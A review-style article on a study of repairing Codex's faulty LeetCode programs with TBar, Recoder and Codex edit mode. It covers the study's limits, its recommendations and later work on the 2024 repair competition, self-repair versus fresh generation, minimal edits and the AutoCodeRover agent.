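Edit mode fixed more programs in total, but the comparison was uneven. TBar and Recoder tried many candidates, and Recoder could generate 100 for every suspicious statement, but each tool stopped at its first plausible patch, so it had only one chance at the private tests. Edit mode had up to 50 attempts per program, and if the researchers submitted every edit that passed the public tests, it had several chances.

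Fan and colleagues did not report how many plausible patches edit mode produced, so readers can't tell whether its patches were more reliable than those of TBar and Recoder or whether it just made more guesses. A programmer who has to review the patches would find 16 correct ones among 20 far more useful than 16 among 200.

More seriously, the researchers did not compare repair with asking Codex for new solutions. Each unsolved task had five wrong programs, so edit mode could make up to 250 edits per task. Codex might have solved some of the same tasks by writing 250 new programs instead. On introductory APPS tasks, allowing 100 unscreened tries instead of five had about doubled its success rate. The researchers had also discarded 45 programs per task from LMDefects, and some of those might have been correct.

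TBar and Recoder also had the advantage of checking their patches against the public tests, which had played no part in writing or choosing Codex's programs. Running these tests may therefore account for some of the nine extra tasks, and the tests could also have been used to screen new solutions. The study shows that repair tools can fix some of Codex's failed programs, but not that repair was the best use of the extra computing time. Later researchers compared repair with generating new solutions.

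Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that their results might not carry over to other models, languages or settings, because they tested one family of language models, worked only in Java and mostly used settings from earlier research. They note that they had to treat edit mode as a black box, though its developer confirmed that it had the same training data as Codex. Outside researchers can no longer repeat this part of the study, because OpenAI retired edit mode and told its users to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo by 4 January 2024.

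### What the researchers recommended

Fan and colleagues advised developers of repair tools to let patches change code beyond the line that fault localization identifies. Their results support this well, because half of the fixes that edit mode produced when its instruction quoted a statement changed code beyond the identified line.

They also advised against adding ever more templates, since a language model can learn more kinds of fixes from more data. TBar fixed nothing that the other tools missed, which fits this advice. They suggested that repair research turn towards program synthesis, which builds new code to meet a requirement, and towards reasoning about what programs do. The evidence for this suggestion is indirect, because the study tested no tools that work this way, such as SemFix and Angelix.

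The researchers proposed giving language models information from syntax trees because Recoder made two fixes that neither TBar nor edit mode with the quoted statement made. One copied an existing statement to an earlier line, and the other shortened a condition. Two programs are weak evidence for redesigning a language model, particularly since edit mode fixed eight that Recoder missed.

The researchers also proposed combining language models with repair tools, using a model's many attempts at a task as patch ingredients. `minSteps` shows how this could work, but the researchers had to find the missing loop and fit it into the program themselves.

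## How the findings were received and retested

No published study seems to have rerun LMDefects with later models. No paper appears to dispute the findings either, though one would be harder to find. Researchers have tested the study's conclusions on other programs and with newer models. Those models can repair many faulty programs, but they often do as well or better by writing new ones.

### Who took up the study

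The study's own authors have discussed it most fully. *Program Repair* (2022), the survey by Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, used Codex's LeetCode programs to argue that repair tools could be useful after a model has written the code. Lyu and colleagues made the same argument in 2024, but cited the many misaligned algorithms as a reason the task was still hard. Other researchers cite the study more briefly. It appears in the reference lists of *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) and *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025), which deals with the kind of fault that neither TBar nor Recoder could fix.

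Researchers took up the same question at two meetings. Roychoudhury and Tan helped organize a seminar for 33 researchers at Dagstuhl in Germany in October 2024. Le Goues, Pradel and colleagues summarized it in *Automated Programming and Program Repair*, and the first topic they listed was whether repair tools could make the last improvements to code from a language model. In January 2025, Roychoudhury co-organized a meeting of 28 researchers in Japan. In *Trusted Automated Programming*, Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla (2025) also asked whether repair tools could supply evidence that the improved code is good enough to accept.

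Most repair research instead used language models as the repair tools. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 189 such papers. It excluded papers that use repair methods to improve language models, a goal close to that of Fan and colleagues.

Two papers from 2023 come closest to repeating the study. In *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant*, ChatGPT wrote more correct LeetCode solutions than Codex at every difficulty level. In *A Critical Review of Large Language Model on Software Engineering*, ChatGPT fixed 109 of 151 faulty human-written contest programs, more than either of two earlier code models did. The programs were newer than ChatGPT's training data.

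Lyu and colleagues retried a single program from the study, `makeFancyString`, which had a bug that made it step back two places instead of one. By 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 could all repair it when told only "fix the issue please". They could also repair it when given a line number, the kind of hint that had worked worst with Codex's edit mode.

This is only one short program, and Fan and colleagues had already published the fix, so the models may have seen it in training. GPT-4's explanation was also vague. In the shortened version the article prints, GPT-4 wrote that the loop would not check the next characters properly, but didn't mention that the program crashes.

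### The 2024 repair competition

A larger follow-up took place in April 2024 at the first Automated Program Repair Competition in Lisbon. Its organizers included Mirchev, Gao and Roychoudhury, who had co-written the study. *Program Repair Competition 2024* (Shariffdeen, Noller and colleagues, 2024) describes a track on AI-written code that followed the study but used programs by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (The competition website's *Competition Results* lists Codex instead.) The track had 100 Java and 100 Python tasks, all based on recent LeetCode problems. A quarter of the problems were hard ones, which the original study had skipped.

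This time, the repair tools had an average of 13 or 14 public tests per program, instead of one to three. Each program passed at least one test and failed at least one, so fault localization could compare passing and failing runs. The organizers judged the patches on about 100 private tests per task, which they generated by running a reference solution on random inputs.

Each tool had 15 minutes per task and could submit up to five patches, which earned or lost points as follows.

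| Result of the patch | Points |
|---|---|
| Passes all public and private tests | 4 |
| Passes all public tests but not all private tests | 2 |
| Fixes the failing public tests but breaks one that used to pass | 1 |
| No patch submitted | 0 |
| Does not fix the failing public tests | −1 |
| Leaves a program that is not valid code | −2 |
| Fails the validation check | −4 |

A tool's score for a task was the average score of its patches, and its final score was the sum over all tasks. Three correct patches for a task earned 4 points, but adding two that failed the public tests lowered the score to 2.

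| Tool | Final score | Correct patches | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Java** | | | | |
| ARJA-e | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| ET | 10 | 13 | 2 | 19 |
| APRER | 8 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4 baseline | −5.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| TBar | −24 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| RepairLLaMA | −105.7 | 1 | 1 | 379 |
| **Python** | | | | |
| RepairCAT | 16 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Darjeeling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 baseline | −26.3 | 64 | 12 | 401 |

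ARJA-e, an evolutionary tool in the tradition of GenProg, won the Java contest. It fixed five of the 100 programs and submitted five correct patches for each. That is a low total for a winner, especially since the organizers had chosen programs that already passed some tests.

The organizers' own baseline, which used GPT-4, fixed no Java programs, but it submitted patches for only five of the 100 tasks. Its 25 patches must have covered at least five tasks, since the limit was five patches per task. It lost at least one point on each of those tasks, so with a score of −5.6 it can't have attempted more than five. Submitting nothing for the other 95 looks more like a technical problem than a fair test of GPT-4. TBar's result is equally uninformative. It lost 24 points on six patches, so all six must have failed the validation check.

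In the Python results, the GPT-4 baseline came last even though it produced 64 correct patches, which means that it fixed at least 13 programs. RepairCAT won without producing a fully correct patch. Given the scoring rules, at most 20 of its 56 patches can have passed all the public tests, and the rest fixed the failing tests but broke others. Darjeeling came second by submitting no patches. The baseline would have won easily under the rule Fan and colleagues had used, which counts a task as solved if at least one patch is correct.

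Shariffdeen and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that wrong patches waste developers' time and reduce their trust in a tool. These effects are reasonable to measure, and the original study had not done so for edit mode. But developers need never have seen the baseline's 401 incorrect patches. Each one failed the validation check, was not valid code or failed the public tests, all of which a program can detect. If the baseline had discarded these patches before submitting, it would have scored more than 50 points, compared with RepairCAT's 16.

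The scores therefore reflect how the organizers set up GPT-4 more than how well it could repair code. The baseline ranked the suspicious lines and then sent GPT-4 a four-sentence prompt with the file's name, the programming language, a description of the bug and the code. Shariffdeen and colleagues mention no step for running the tests on a patch and trying again, which repair tools have always had.

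The same baseline won both contests for repairing student assignments, where its prompt also included a correct reference solution. It fixed 87 of 100 Python assignments. This task is much easier, but the outcome shows how much the result depended on the prompt's contents.

### Repair or a fresh start?

Fan and colleagues had not checked whether Codex would have solved as many tasks by generating new programs instead of repairing old ones. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model. In self-repair, a model writes a program, runs it on the tests, explains what went wrong and writes a corrected version. The researchers compared this with generating the same total number of programs without repair. They used problems from HumanEval and 300 tasks from APPS, and unlike Fan and colleagues,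 they gave the models access to all the tests.

The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. On APPS, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many different programs and repaired each one once. With ten first attempts and one repair of each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. This explanation fits the large share of misaligned algorithms among Codex's programs.

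GPT-4 was also weak at diagnosing faults. When human programmers explained the faults instead, the share of its repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

These models are now old, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that up to four rounds of self-repair raised the HumanEval scores of all seven models tested by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points. But those gains are relative to a single attempt. When Arimbur compared repair with fresh attempts on four models, repair did at least as well for three.

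*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured the value of feedback separately from the value of an extra attempt. Three small models retried failed programs under several conditions. In one they received the real test output, in another only a notice that the program had failed, and in a third they started from scratch, without their earlier program. Starting from scratch worked best for the two smallest models and tied for best for the third. The real test output helped no more than the notice. Models given their earlier program wrote almost the same one again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch.

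In all of these experiments the models repaired their own programs, but Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, tested whether OpenAI's models could repair programs written by people. Seven users of the contest site Codeforces supplied about 3,000 submissions, and the researchers matched faulty programs with the same user's later, accepted version. They gave GPT-5.1 each problem alone and had it write a solution from scratch. They also gave it each problem with the faulty program, which it had to fix by changing as few lines as possible.

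The researchers grouped the programs by how similar the faulty version was to the user's own fix. They measured similarity by dividing the number of shared lines by the total number of shared, deleted and added lines. For example, if a user changes one line of a 20-line program, the versions share 19 lines, with one deleted and one added, so the similarity is 19/21, or about 0.9.

| Similarity to the user's fix | Programs | Solved from scratch | Solved by minimal fix |
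|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 97% | 83% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 66 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 115 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.9–1 | 115 | 93% | 95% |

Overall, GPT-5.1 solved about 96% from scratch and 89% by repair. Repair came out ahead only where the user's own fix was smallest, and there the difference was about two programs. (Stoica and colleagues conclude that writing from scratch has its greatest advantage on very small fixes. That is roughly true of GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, but not of GPT-5.1.)

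The faulty program thus hindered more than it helped, even though the repair prompt included Codeforces' verdict on it, such as "wrong answer". The researchers had already excluded cases where the user changed most of the program, which should have favoured repair.

There are reasons for caution, however. Seven users are a small sample, and some of the faulty programs are successive attempts by the same person at the same problem. The problems may also have been in GPT-5.1's training data, which would probably help it more with writing a known solution than with finding someone else's mistake. The model was also called only once per program and could not run the tests and try again.

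The instruction to change little may have lowered the repair scores. When Stoica and colleagues used an automatically optimized prompt with stricter rules, GPT-5.1 kept more of the original code in most groups but solved fewer problems, about 84% overall. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) found that a gentler request had the opposite effect. They planted one or two small errors in each of 400 working Python programs and tested a wide range of models. Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" raised the average success rate by 2.3 points. The planted errors never needed changes to more than two lines, so keeping the rest of the code did not prevent a correct fix. Real mistakes in contest programs can need larger changes, which a strict limit may rule out.

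Without a request for minimal changes, models tend to change far too much. To correct a one-line error in one of these programs, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Even an explicit request may not be enough. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.1-Codex was told to make minimal changes. Its programs passed the tests 76% of the time, but only about 40% of its edits were needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, and 72% of its edits were needed, so a correct answer doesn't require heavy rewriting.

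Fan and colleagues recommended that repair tools change code beyond the suspicious line. Language models can do this, but they change more than they need to. This hardly matters on a contest site, where only the tests count. But a developer has to review every changed line, and a student who receives a completely new program may not learn what was wrong with the old one.

### From repair tools to agents

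Fan and Roychoudhury next developed AutoCodeRover with Yuntong Zhang and Haifeng Ruan, and released a paper on it in April 2024. AutoCodeRover combines a language model with program analysis. It is an agent, meaning that the model chooses which tools to use and when. It takes a bug report or feature request in plain language, searches the project for relevant code and writes a patch. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, bought the spin-off company in February 2025 and launched a product based on AutoCodeRover in May 2026, according to NUS Computing (2026).

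AutoCodeRover adopts several of the study's recommendations. It searches a program's syntax tree for classes and methods instead of treating the project as a set of text files, which gives the model the structural information the study proposed providing. It can use fault localization to narrow the search without confining the patch to one line. The model writes the patch, so there is no list of templates to extend. AutoCodeRover has no obvious counterpart to the study's proposal to assemble patches from a model's other failed solutions.

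Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) also recommend reasoning more about what programs do, but for a different purpose. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, they argue that the main barrier to automatic programming is now trust. They write that models can easily produce code that is almost correct, but developers hesitate to accept it, partly because there is no colleague to ask or hold responsible when it fails. They want agents to supply evidence with their patches. An agent could generate tests from the request, work out what each function is meant to do and check the patch against that, or write a proof that another program can verify.

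They offer little direct evidence that trust is the main barrier. They cite a blog post about how workplaces adopt generative AI in general, and Roychoudhury now advises Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. But the original study also shows the need for better evidence that a patch is correct, since most of TBar's and Recoder's plausible patches were wrong.
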